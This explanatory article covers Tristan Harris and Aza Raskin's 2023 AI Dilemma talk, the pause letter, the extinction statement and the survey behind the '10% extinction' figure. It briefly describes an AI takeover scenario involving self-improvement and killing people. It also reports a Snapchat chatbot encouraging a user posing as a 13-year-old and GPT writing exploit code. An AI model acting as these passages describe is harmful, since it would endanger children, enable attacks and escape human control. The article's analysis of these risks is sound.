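# Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

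## What Harris and Raskin said about AI before the pause letter

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin are American technologists who founded the Center for Humane Technology in San Francisco in 2018 with Randima Fernando. The nonprofit became known for its criticism of social media, and in early 2023 its founders turned to artificial intelligence. That March, Harris and Raskin both signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their largest systems. Both are also listed as signatories to a one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of human extinction from AI. Before either document came out, they had been making a narrower request, that companies release AI products to the public more slowly.

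The request grew out of their earlier work. Harris was a design ethicist at Google, where in 2013 he circulated a presentation urging colleagues to respect users' attention. He left at the end of 2015. Harris, and later the Center, criticized the attention economy, in which social media companies compete for users' time and whatever keeps people scrolling wins, whether or not it does them any good. He likened the phone to a slot machine, which pays out just often enough to keep a person pulling the lever. The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), in which both men appear, made this argument and reached 38 million households in its first month. Since 2017 Raskin has also been part of the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to decode animal communication, and he told audiences in 2023 that he loved a great deal about the technology.

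The Center for Humane Technology says its turn to AI began with people inside the industry. *The AI Dilemma* (2023), its web page for the podcast version of the founders' talk, describes a gap between what the public hears from chief executives and what people close to the risks inside AI laboratories were telling the Center. The founders turned those concerns into slides and showed them to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Harris compared hearing from these insiders to getting a telephone call in 1944 from Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the making of the atomic bomb, asking for outside help. He explained that Oppenheimer stood for a large number of worried people. He did not name them, so audiences could not judge how many there were, or whether they feared extinction or only careless products.

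*Training* is the computation that produces an AI model. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the computer predicts missing or upcoming words in enormous quantities of text and adjusts the model when the predictions are wrong. *Deployment* is the release of the trained model to the public, or its installation in products such as a search engine or a messaging app. A company can train a model without deploying it, so slowing deployment need not slow training. The *takeover scenario* is the feared outcome in which AI more capable than people escapes human control and kills or disempowers them. It could in principle begin with a model that was never deployed.

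### The AI Dilemma talk

Harris and Raskin gave the talk repeatedly. The version that circulates dates from 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its stronger model GPT-4. In The Singju Post's transcript, they start from three rules of technology. The first is that a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibility. Their example is the legal right to privacy, which nobody needed until mass-produced cameras came on the market, and which the jurist Louis Brandeis then had to devise more or less from scratch. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, since no single player can stop it.

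Harris then presented social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI. A fairly simple program behind every feed calculates which photo or video will keep a particular person scrolling. He said the engineers only wanted to maximise engagement, but that this innocuous aim led to addiction, polarisation, shortened attention spans, fake news and the breakdown of democracy. In his telling, humanity lost this first contact and has not been able to reverse the result because of what he and Raskin call entanglement, meaning that politics, journalism and teenagers' social lives now run through the platforms.

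Much of their case for acting in 2023 rests on that idea. They argued that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, was the "second contact", and that there was still time to set terms because companies had not yet built it into everything. The parallel with social media is looser than it sounds, though. A social media feed is optimized for one measurable goal, and the Center's critique of social media was always about that goal. Harris conceded that the new systems were "not even optimizing for anything particularly". The race among companies did carry over from the first contact to the second, and he told the audience that this race, more than any single product, was his subject.

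Most of the harms Harris and Raskin listed were things people might do to each other with the new tools. They said three seconds of recorded speech were now enough to clone a voice, so a fraudster could phone a parent posing as their child. Raskin said he had pasted the code of an email server into GPT, asked for its vulnerabilities, and received a working program to exploit them. Harris added automated blackmail, personalised propaganda for extremists and what he called "reality collapse". Raskin predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that later elections would go to whichever side had more computing power. Both men expected companies to compete for intimacy as they had once competed for attention, each wanting its chatbot to be the user's closest companion.

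Their most concrete example was Raskin's test of a chatbot that Snapchat had just added to its app. He posed as a 13-year-old planning a trip with a man 18 years older, and the chatbot responded with friendly encouragement and no warning about the man. Unlike the election forecast, this example concerns a product already on sale to a young audience and needs no assumption about future capabilities. It also points directly to a remedy, which is to test such products before giving them to children.

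Harris and Raskin referred to nuclear weapons throughout the talk, both to convey the scale of AI's effects and to show that coordination can succeed. Raskin quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, a friend of both men, as saying that AI is to the "virtual and symbolic world" what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. Harris said that a well-informed person in 1944 would have expected either the end of the world or a bomb in every country, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons and governments signed test ban treaties. He described the television film *The Day After* (1983), which showed 100 million Americans the effects of a nuclear war, and the panel discussion that followed the broadcast. Raskin wanted a similar televised discussion about AI among the heads of the laboratories, safety experts and civic figures. Harris admitted that AI would be much harder to contain, since it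 needs no uranium and spreads more like calculus.

### The odds of extinction and the demand for slower deployment

Early in the talk, before the three rules, Harris said that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct from an inability to control AI. Many people remember the talk for this statistic. He compared the risk to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it think there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone on board. He repeated the statistic and the comparison towards the end.

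In between, Harris and Raskin told the audience that the takeover scenario was not their subject. Harris called it the "AGI apocalypse" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people across most tasks) and asked Raskin to define it. Raskin described an AI that becomes smarter than humans, begins to improve itself, and then grants someone's wish to be the richest person in the world by killing everyone else. "That's not what we're here to talk about," he said, though he called it a "significant and real concern".

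Later in the talk, Raskin devoted a whole passage to self-improvement, which is a step in the scenario he had set aside. He reported that researchers had found a way for a language model to generate its own training data and select the parts that improved it, and that another model had learned to make computer code run faster. He concluded that nuclear weapons do not make stronger nuclear weapons, but "AI makes stronger AI". He and Harris also spent time on abilities that appear in models without anyone having planned them, such as answering questions in Persian after training to answer them only in English. Harris said that he was not attributing minds or goals to the systems, but an audience could still fairly conclude that it had heard the first half of the takeover argument.

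Harris said that he and Raskin had asked all the leading AI safety people they knew, in dozens of phone calls, what would help most, and that the answer was to "selectively slow down the public deployment of these large language model AIs". He added, "This is not about stopping the research," and said the proposal did not mean that AI should not be built. He compared it to the rules for drugs and aircraft, which require the maker to show that a product is safe before the public uses it. Raskin relayed two further suggestions, that companies should check who receives a new model and that they should pay for the damage if a model leaks and someone misuses it.

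Harris also answered the objection that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. He argued that the United States would instead lose through unregulated deployment, which would make American society incoherent, as social media had. Raskin added that Chinese developers followed American releases closely and that Facebook's latest model had leaked onto the internet within days, so holding models back would slow China too. Harris said American companies could still do research "as fast as possible" but release less of it.

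This remedy fits scams, propaganda and the Snapchat chatbot well but the extinction statistic badly. If the danger is a system that its makers cannot control, fast research behind closed doors does not reduce it and may make it harder for outsiders to see. A company that cannot rush a product to market does have less reason to rush the research, which gives safety work more time. Harris and Raskin may well have had something like this in mind, given how much weight they put on competition, but permission to research at full speed weakens that argument. The nuclear comparison has the same weakness. Harris called public deployment the "above ground testing of AI", and the test ban treaty of 1963 ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere but left all three countries free to continue underground.

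### Where the extinction figure comes from

The statistic comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. According to the survey's summary, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is close to the figure in the talk, and a quarter of all respondents put the chance at zero.

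That 48% comes from a different question from the one Harris described. AI Impacts asked people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The question did not mention control. A separate question asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered said 10% or more.

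The sentence in the talk matches a real survey result in wording and size, except that it omits the disempowerment clause. But few people answered the question behind that result. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, gives the number of answers to each question, along with the results of a much larger survey from autumn 2023.

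| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 559 answers; 48% gave at least a 10% chance | 2,704 answers; 38% did |
| Extinction or disempowerment through inability to control AI | 162 answers; median 10% | 661 answers; 51% gave at least a 10% chance |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general | 149 answers; median 5% | 1,321 answers; 47% gave at least a 10% chance |

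In March 2023, "half of AI researchers" meant half of 162 people. A sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way, which doesn't account for any differences between people who answer such surveys and those who ignore them. The later survey supported Harris's claim with a larger sample. Four times as many people answered the control question in 2023, and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance. However, the better-known figure of 48% fell by ten percentage points.

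The figures also vary with the wording of the question, which is a reason for caution, and Harris used the wording that produces the highest figure. Extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall, yet in 2022 its median was twice as high. AI Impacts suggests that this may be noise, because different random groups answered the two questions, or may reflect the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

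Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers critics of the method in *FAQ*. She explains that the software randomly assigned each person one version of the extinction questions, so respondents had not skipped the others. The smaller group for each version makes the results less precise but does not bias them. The invitations did not mention risk. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of such machines produced the same 5% median as everyone else, so worried enthusiasts cannot account for it. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks their use is to refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

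Other surveys, which asked different questions, produced lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which forecasters with strong track records gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. In a 2019 survey of authors at the same two conferences, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Serious concern among specialists is well documented, but 10% is one of several estimates, and survey results on this subject are unstable.

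The plane analogy is harder to defend than the survey figure. Aircraft engineers judge an existing machine with a known record of failures, while the researchers were judging future systems. Their combined forecast in 2022 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. Harris told his audience that companies were already boarding humanity onto the plane, but his examples were ChatGPT, Microsoft's taskbar and Snapchat, which the survey had not asked about.

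### Early criticism and the NBC interview

Some journalists who heard the talk objected to its tone. Steven Levy of WIRED wrote an article titled "How to Start an AI Panic". According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, he compared the presentation to *The Social Dilemma*, whose tone reminded him of *Reefer Madness*, a lurid anti-cannabis film of the 1930s. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes him as saying that AI calls for thoughtfulness, but that it is "hard to think clearly if it’s presented as the apocalypse". Another listener, in *Is the AI Wolf Really at the Door*, likened the talk to a "policy panic attack" and worried that people stop listening after too many alarms.

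Harris and Raskin partly answered this in the talk itself, where they spoke of medical discoveries and other benefits and said outright that the apocalypse was not their topic. But the order of the material works against the disclaimer. Someone who has just pictured a doomed aircraft will probably find telephone fraud more alarming than the evidence warrants. When the Center for Humane Technology published the talk on 24 March, it put the extinction figure first among its "major takeaways" and left out the remark that the takeover scenario was not the subject. Techdirt later described the event as a lecture on how AI could wipe out humanity, which is unfair to what the speakers said but understandable given what they emphasised.

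The same month, NBC's Lester Holt interviewed both men. Holt cited the other form of the survey finding, that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and asked Raskin for his own view. "I don't know!" Raskin said. When Holt remarked that this was frightening in itself, Raskin returned to the aeroplane analogy. His candid reply made clear that they had taken the most alarming number in their campaign from others. The Snapchat test and the case for slower deployment did not depend on that number.

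Harris and Raskin still continued to use the AI Impacts survey. On 24 March they published a New York Times essay with Harari that AI Impacts lists among the works citing its survey. According to Fortune (2023), the three warned in the essay that AI released irresponsibly threatens the "foundations of our society". That fear is about institutions and is much closer to the Center's older work on social media than to the takeover scenario.

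Holt also asked whether it was realistic to tell the head of a Silicon Valley company to pause. Harris agreed that it was unrealistic for a single company. He said ChatGPT's launch had been a starting gun, and every competitor now believed it would lose to Microsoft if it held back. Companies would have to agree to pause together, as governments had done over nuclear tests. Harris was again talking about deployment. The pause letter addressed every laboratory, as his argument required, but it called for a pause in training.

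## The March 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while other AI development continued. It asked that the pause be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

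The Future of Life Institute tried to clarify the vague phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It explained that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover every training run above some threshold, but it did not name a figure. It was also unclear whether anyone would have to stop work at once. OODA Loop's *In an Open Letter, Tristan Harris, et. al. Call for a Pause* reprints an OpenAI spokesperson's statement to WIRED that the company was not then training GPT-5.

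The letter combines concern about harm that AI already causes with the fear of losing control. It asks whether people should let machines fill the news with propaganda, automate all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilization. Deceptive content was already a problem. The weekend before the letter's release, a fake photograph of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat went viral and fooled the technology journalist Casey Newton, as he admitted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. The question about nonhuman minds concerns a possible AI takeover. The letter's first footnote also covers both concerns, listing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of language models, alongside Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that outthink and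 overpower people.

The signatories also wanted a list of policies:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling real content from synthetic and of tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

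Much of this part of the letter concerns products in use and would have been worthwhile without a pause. It is also the part closest to the AI Dilemma talk, in which Raskin had suggested making companies pay when someone misuses a leaked model.

### How Harris and Raskin signed

EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* includes a copy of the signatory list, which gives Harris's title as "Executive Director, Center for Humane Technology". OODA Loop's copy lists Raskin as cofounder of "Center for Humane Technology / Earth Species Project", with two other affiliations. TechPlugged's *Tech Leaders and AI Experts Call for Six-Month Pause* preserves a news report from the week of the letter's release that calls both men signatories.

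At first, a name on the list was weak evidence that the person had signed, because someone shared the letter on social media before the Future of Life Institute was ready and pranksters added people who had never signed. The institute responded that it had improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list were genuine. Harris is listed a few lines below the institute's own officers. A 2023 TIME profile is better evidence for his signature. It links him to the letter and reports his reaction to its failure, though it overstates his role by saying he "released" it. Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. The institute did not name those heads, so Harris could have been one of them, but it added that the other signatories learned of the letter only when it asked them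 to sign. The evidence for Raskin's signature is the published lists and the news report, and neither man appears to have disowned his signature.

Harris and Raskin seem to have signed as individuals, with the Center for Humane Technology as their affiliation. The Center's web page for its podcast episode of 11 May 2023, *AI Myths and Misconceptions*, does not mention the letter, even though it lists "We can't afford to pause or slow down" as a myth and recommends a New York Times essay by the founders. Still, Harris signed under his title as head of the organisation. OODA Loop called his signature "the real headline" and thought it gave the letter instant credibility.

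### The New York Times essay

The essay appeared on 24 March. The letter is dated 22 March but became public only on 28 and 29 March, so OODA Loop is wrong to describe the essay as Harris's follow-up. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the institute collected hundreds of signatures in the weeks before the letter's publication. Harris and Raskin could therefore already have read the letter, or even signed it, when their essay came out. The essay did not call for a pause in training.

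Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, open with the doomed aeroplane from the talk. They restore the clause about permanent disempowerment that Harris had left out, but attribute the result to a survey of "over 700" researchers, when only 162 had answered the question behind it. The rest of the essay is about language and says almost nothing about machines killing people. Laws, money, religion and computer code are all made of language, they write, so a system that has mastered language can "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization". They imagine people living among stories, images and policies shaped by a nonhuman intelligence that knows their weaknesses and can befriend them. They warn that by 2028 humans might no longer run the US presidential race. They argue that such a system could control a society without robots or brain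 implants, and could use stories to make people shoot others.

This is a different kind of loss of control from the takeover scenario that Raskin had described in the talk. It happens through products that people use every day, and the argument extends the Center's account of social media, which the essay repeats. The three therefore write that systems as powerful as GPT-4 should not become entangled with billions of lives "at a pace faster than cultures can safely absorb them". They ask world leaders to "buy time" to modernise institutions before politics and the economy come to depend on AI. They do not explain how, and Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*, noted that the essay had no specific ideas for regulation or legislation.

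The pause letter is far more specific, but its supporters also talked about time. In the institute's newsletter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023) gave the letter's key message as "Our societies need time to adapt", which would fit the essay equally well. The disagreement is over which activity has to slow down to provide that time.

### Pausing training and slowing deployment

In the talk, Harris had told his audience that companies could research as fast as they liked if they released less. The pause letter asked laboratories to pause the training of models stronger than GPT-4. A laboratory that started training such a model in April 2023, let only its own researchers use it and sold nothing new would have been doing what Harris asked, but it would have gone against the letter from the first day of training.

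The pause would not have affected a company that trained no models itself but put GPT-4 in a messaging app for teenagers, because the Future of Life Institute expressly exempted systems already on the market. Harris and Raskin had complained about a very similar case at Snapchat. Someone worried mainly about Snapchat's chatbot, or about cloned voices, would have gained little from six months without larger models.

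The two requests differ over the stage when a model has been trained but not released, and GPT-4 had been through that stage. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had spent more than six months on the model's safety after training it. The public could not use GPT-4 during those months, which is roughly what a cautious approach to deployment looks like. A pause on training anything stronger than its predecessor would have kept OpenAI from making GPT-4 at all.

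The talk's request for slower deployment and the letter's request for a pause in training both put the burden of proof on the developer. A chapter of the talk's published video, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), is titled "Presume public deployments are unsafe". The letter's central sentence is that powerful systems "should be developed only once we are confident" of good effects and manageable risks. The talk's test applies before a model is released, and the letter's applies before it is built. Which is better depends on the danger. Slower deployment would not stop a trained model from leaking, as Meta's had that month, or stop a company from using an unreleased model to help build the next one. But a public release is easy to observe, while training takes place inside data centres. To verify a pause, someone would have to monitor large concentrations of computing power, and in March 2023 the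 signatories were still asking governments to set up that kind of oversight.

Hilary Sutcliffe, who writes on the governance of technology, noticed the difference at the time. Sutcliffe found Harris and Raskin's talk compelling and concluded that the products already on sale were the problem. The resulting article, *Large language models don't need a pause on research* (Sutcliffe, 2023), called instead for companies to recall those products at once. A recall goes further than Harris and Raskin did, but in the direction they had set.

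Neither man appears to have explained publicly why he supported both a pause in training and a slowdown in releases. The closest thing to an explanation is Harris's view of competition. He had told NBC that month that companies would have to slow down together, and in an undated podcast interview with Technically Optimistic he said that the race to deploy was "setting a clock rate for the industry" at which nobody could make safe decisions. One could infer that, if deployment drives everything else, both measures would slow the race, and a person could reasonably support whichever was proposed. But when the Center for Humane Technology argued in May that the West could safely pause or slow down, it again wrote about the reckless deployment of AI and did not mention training.

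### Critics and other signatories

The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper cited in the letter's first footnote, called the letter a "hot mess". A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. If language models are stochastic parrots, it makes little sense to warn of "digital minds" that nobody can control. One objection, as Newton summarises it in Platformer, is that doom-laden warnings end up helping AI companies by making their products seem much more powerful than they are.

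The Center for Humane Technology had recently described ChatGPT in similar terms. In February, its podcast page *Synthetic Humanity* (2023) called ChatGPT "an incredibly sophisticated word predictor" that was not knowledgeable but was very good at guessing. Five weeks later, the Center's founders wrote in a New York Times essay that humanity had "summoned an alien intelligence". The release of GPT-4 in between may explain some of the change in tone. Bender's objection applies to the essay at least as much as to the letter.

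The Future of Life Institute replied that it might be wrong about how soon machines would match people at almost any task, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It added that people could already misuse existing systems, whatever they were called. This second point supports Harris and Raskin better, because a cloned voice can deceive a parent whether or not the software understands anything. Bender's criticism therefore does not rule out most of the harms in their talk. It is a stronger objection to the essay's claim that AI was "seizing the master key to civilization."

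Newton cites another criticism, from the columnist Ezra Klein, that business models matter more than speed, because an AI system paid for by advertising could manipulate people however slowly it arrived. The Center had spent years making the same case about social media, and a six-month pause in training would not have addressed that problem. Newton accepted these criticisms as good and necessary but still supported the pause as a minor request given the pace of change. Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, signed the letter but asked the institute to remove his name a day later because he had misgivings about its focus on long-term risks.

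Struckman and Kupiec found in their interviews that people who signed the letter did not necessarily agree with everything in it. They were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when they emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 of them from people they spoke to directly. Almost none of the contributors had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientists Moshe Vardi and Ricardo Baeza-Yates both had strong objections. Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", while Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons were wrong but saw that the letter could have a public impact.

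The contributors all believed that AI was moving too fast. Some hoped to give companies an excuse for caution, and others wanted to reach regulators or the public. Their worries were mostly those raised in the AI Dilemma talk, including false information, emotional attachment to chatbots and fraud with cloned voices, though they talked more about lost jobs. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

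Several signatories favoured something nearer to Harris's proposal than to the letter's. Phillip Isola of MIT would have preferred to confine AI development to research, though he admitted that research and industry are hard to separate. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong regulation of industry that did not inhibit research. So Harris and Raskin were not unusual in signing a letter whose main demand differed from their own. The study is small, and the people who answered the emails may differ from those who ignored them, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. It is good evidence that signatories meant different things by signing, but it does not show what Harris and Raskin meant.

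### What followed

The laboratories did not pause. Two days after the letter's release, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to a pause in a podcast interview (Mollman, 2023). Some people in the industry had signed, including Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI (Fortune, 2023). The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. According to TIME, Harris was hardly surprised that no laboratory stopped, and hoped the letter had at least made them think.

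Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, expressed a similar view six months later. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he says that he never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause but that "no company can pause alone". He considered the letter a success, citing US Senate hearings and the AI safety summit that the British government was preparing for November.

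This is the organiser's own verdict, and it holds the letter to a somewhat lower standard than the institute's "central hope" in March, which was that the competing companies would coordinate a pause. The institute may not have expected that to happen, and it did not. The letter's effect on politics is harder to judge, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming politicians at the same time.

Tegmark still wanted a halt to more powerful models until they met agreed safety standards. He proposed an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a medicine. Albergotti asked whether testing a finished system would come too late, since it would already exist. Tegmark answered that governments regulate even laboratory research on dangerous viruses. Harris and Raskin had made the same comparison with medicines in March, but only for products headed for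 public release.

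## The May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. This San Francisco nonprofit does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI and is separate from the Center for Humane Technology. Its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) says that the world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", together with other dangers to whole societies "such as pandemics and nuclear war".

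In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that experts and journalists were already discussing many risks from AI, but that it could be hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. They wanted to open up that discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's executive director, who called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such fears only in private. The Center for Humane Technology had said it turned to AI because of a similar gap between private worry and public talk, so this aim may well have appealed to Harris and Raskin.

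Hendrycks kept the text to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about the nature of the danger or what to do about it could still sign. He told Roose that a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The statement then reached the major AI laboratories, where some employees also signed. By the day of release it had more than 350 signatures.

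### The entries for Harris and Raskin

Both men signed at the launch or within about a day of it. An Internet Archive copy of the list from 31 May 2023 gives Raskin as "Cofounder, Center for Humane Technology, The Earth Species Project" and Harris as "Executive Director, Center for Humane Technology". The organisers sorted signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures" and put both men in the second group. The Center for AI Safety's full list still had the same two entries in 2024.

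This is better evidence than the early copies of the pause letter, to which pranksters had added false names. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says the organisers verified signatories through email confirmation or personal contact. It describes only this general procedure, not a check on any particular person, but there is little reason to doubt either signature.

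The list on the Center for AI Safety's site in January 2026 omits both men, but this does not suggest that they withdrew. The center had cut the page to 50 names, the first 49 from the full list followed by Hendrycks. The cut also removed Max Tegmark, who organised the pause letter, and Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys.

If Harris or Raskin commented publicly on signing, the comment did not become well known. Their reasons can only be inferred from the statement and from what they said elsewhere.

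### How the statement differs from the pause letter

The extinction statement and the pause letter have less in common than their reception suggests. Reporters treated the statement as a follow-up to the letter, and Goudarzi (2023) called it "yet another warning".

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, loss of control of civilization | Human extinction |
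| Action asked | A halt of at least six months in training models stronger than GPT-4, and a list of policies | Global priority for reducing the risk, with no specific measure |
| Prominent signatories | Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio | Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Prominent absentees | Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Musk, Wozniak, the leaders of Meta |

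The most conspicuous new signatories were the company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, remarks that the 22-word statement is hardly more nuanced, but that it omits the pause. Meyer suspects that the lack of detail attracted the company heads, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next.

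Whatever their motives, the extinction statement placed no limits on the people who signed it. A company head could sign it and start training a larger model the next day without breaking any promise. The pause letter would have ruled that out. The extinction statement also proposed no joint action to slow the race among companies, which Harris and Raskin had called their real subject, so on remedies it was further from their talk than the pause letter had been.

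Meta was also conspicuously absent, as the press release pointed out. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed by the day of release. Andrew Ng, a well-known teacher of machine learning, did not sign either. A letter in Ng's newsletter is headlined "Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!" but expresses respect for scientists who had signed.

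The short text brought in people who disagreed about much else. Andrew Barto and Phillip Isola, who had signed the pause letter but favoured a different remedy, were on the new list by 31 May. By 2024 it also included Moshe Vardi, another reluctant signatory of the pause letter. Other signatories included specialists in pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, a former president of Estonia, and the musician Grimes.

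### What signing one sentence commits a person to

A person who signs the extinction statement accepts that AI could cause human extinction, and that the chance is high enough for the world to make reducing it a priority. The statement does not specify how likely extinction is, how soon it might happen or by what route, so a signatory could put the chance at 1% or 90%, and need not expect AI to take over. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reports that the Center for AI Safety divided the risks of AI into eight categories, including chemical weapons designed with AI, personalised disinformation and machines that evolve beyond human control.

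Many readers still took the statement to be about rogue AI. KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* reported it alongside worries about AI systems "outsmarting humans and running wild". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, found the phrase "risk from AI" ambiguous but thought it implied an autonomous rogue agent. They objected that a "rogue human" with AI's help would be able to do the same damage much sooner.

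Not everyone who signed the statement believed that AI posed a risk of human extinction. The signatories included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI smarter than people would probably kill everyone, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School. On 1 June, two days after the release, Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*: "I actually don’t think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no cause for panic, and had believed he was signing a statement to that effect.

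Schneier explained the misunderstanding. He had recently given a talk that grouped AI with nuclear weapons and synthetic biology as technologies that make people too powerful for their systems of government. When he read the statement, he noticed the comparison and agreed that the world could spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead. The New York Times and BBC headlines, which led with that word, surprised him. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

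His name was still on the full list in 2024. The organisers wanted to make it common knowledge how many people took the most severe risks seriously, but their count included at least one person who had publicly rejected the risk the statement named. Other signatories may also have rejected it without ever writing a clarification. A signature is good evidence that someone wanted AI's dangers taken more seriously, but weaker evidence of what that person expected to happen.

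Harris and Raskin are unlikely to have made Schneier's mistake. Harris had cited a survey figure about extinction twice in the AI Dilemma talk, and Raskin had called the takeover scenario a real concern. Their signatures are consistent with that position, since a person can believe a danger is real and want governments to work on it while spending most of his own time on something else. Raskin had told NBC that he did not have an estimate of the odds, but signing did not require one, and not knowing whether AI will end in disaster is a reason to want the question near the top of the agenda.

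The signatures changed how Harris and Raskin presented themselves. They had told their audience in March that the apocalypse was not their topic, but the statement they signed in May mentions no danger from AI other than extinction.

### Publicity and regulatory capture

Some critics suspected the companies of using the statement to advertise their products. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was useful marketing for an executive like Altman. On this view, a product that might end the world must be very capable, so customers and investors may want a share in it.

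Others suspected, with reason, an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the rules meant to restrain them. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that month that AI needed regulation, and he supported compulsory government licences for the makers of the largest models. A week before the statement, he and two other OpenAI executives proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. An established company can easily afford a licence that might keep a newcomer out. Lazar and colleagues argued that such rules would further strengthen the leading companies, and that people should be wary of those who want both to sell a dangerous technology and to be in charge of controlling its dangers.

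The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and speculated that the publicity might be connected to the executives' calls for regulation. The organisation did not immediately answer when the Los Angeles Times asked where its money came from. The newspaper compared the situation with social media, where Facebook had asked for regulation and was then included in the discussions when legislators wrote it. Harris and Raskin had campaigned against social media companies for years.

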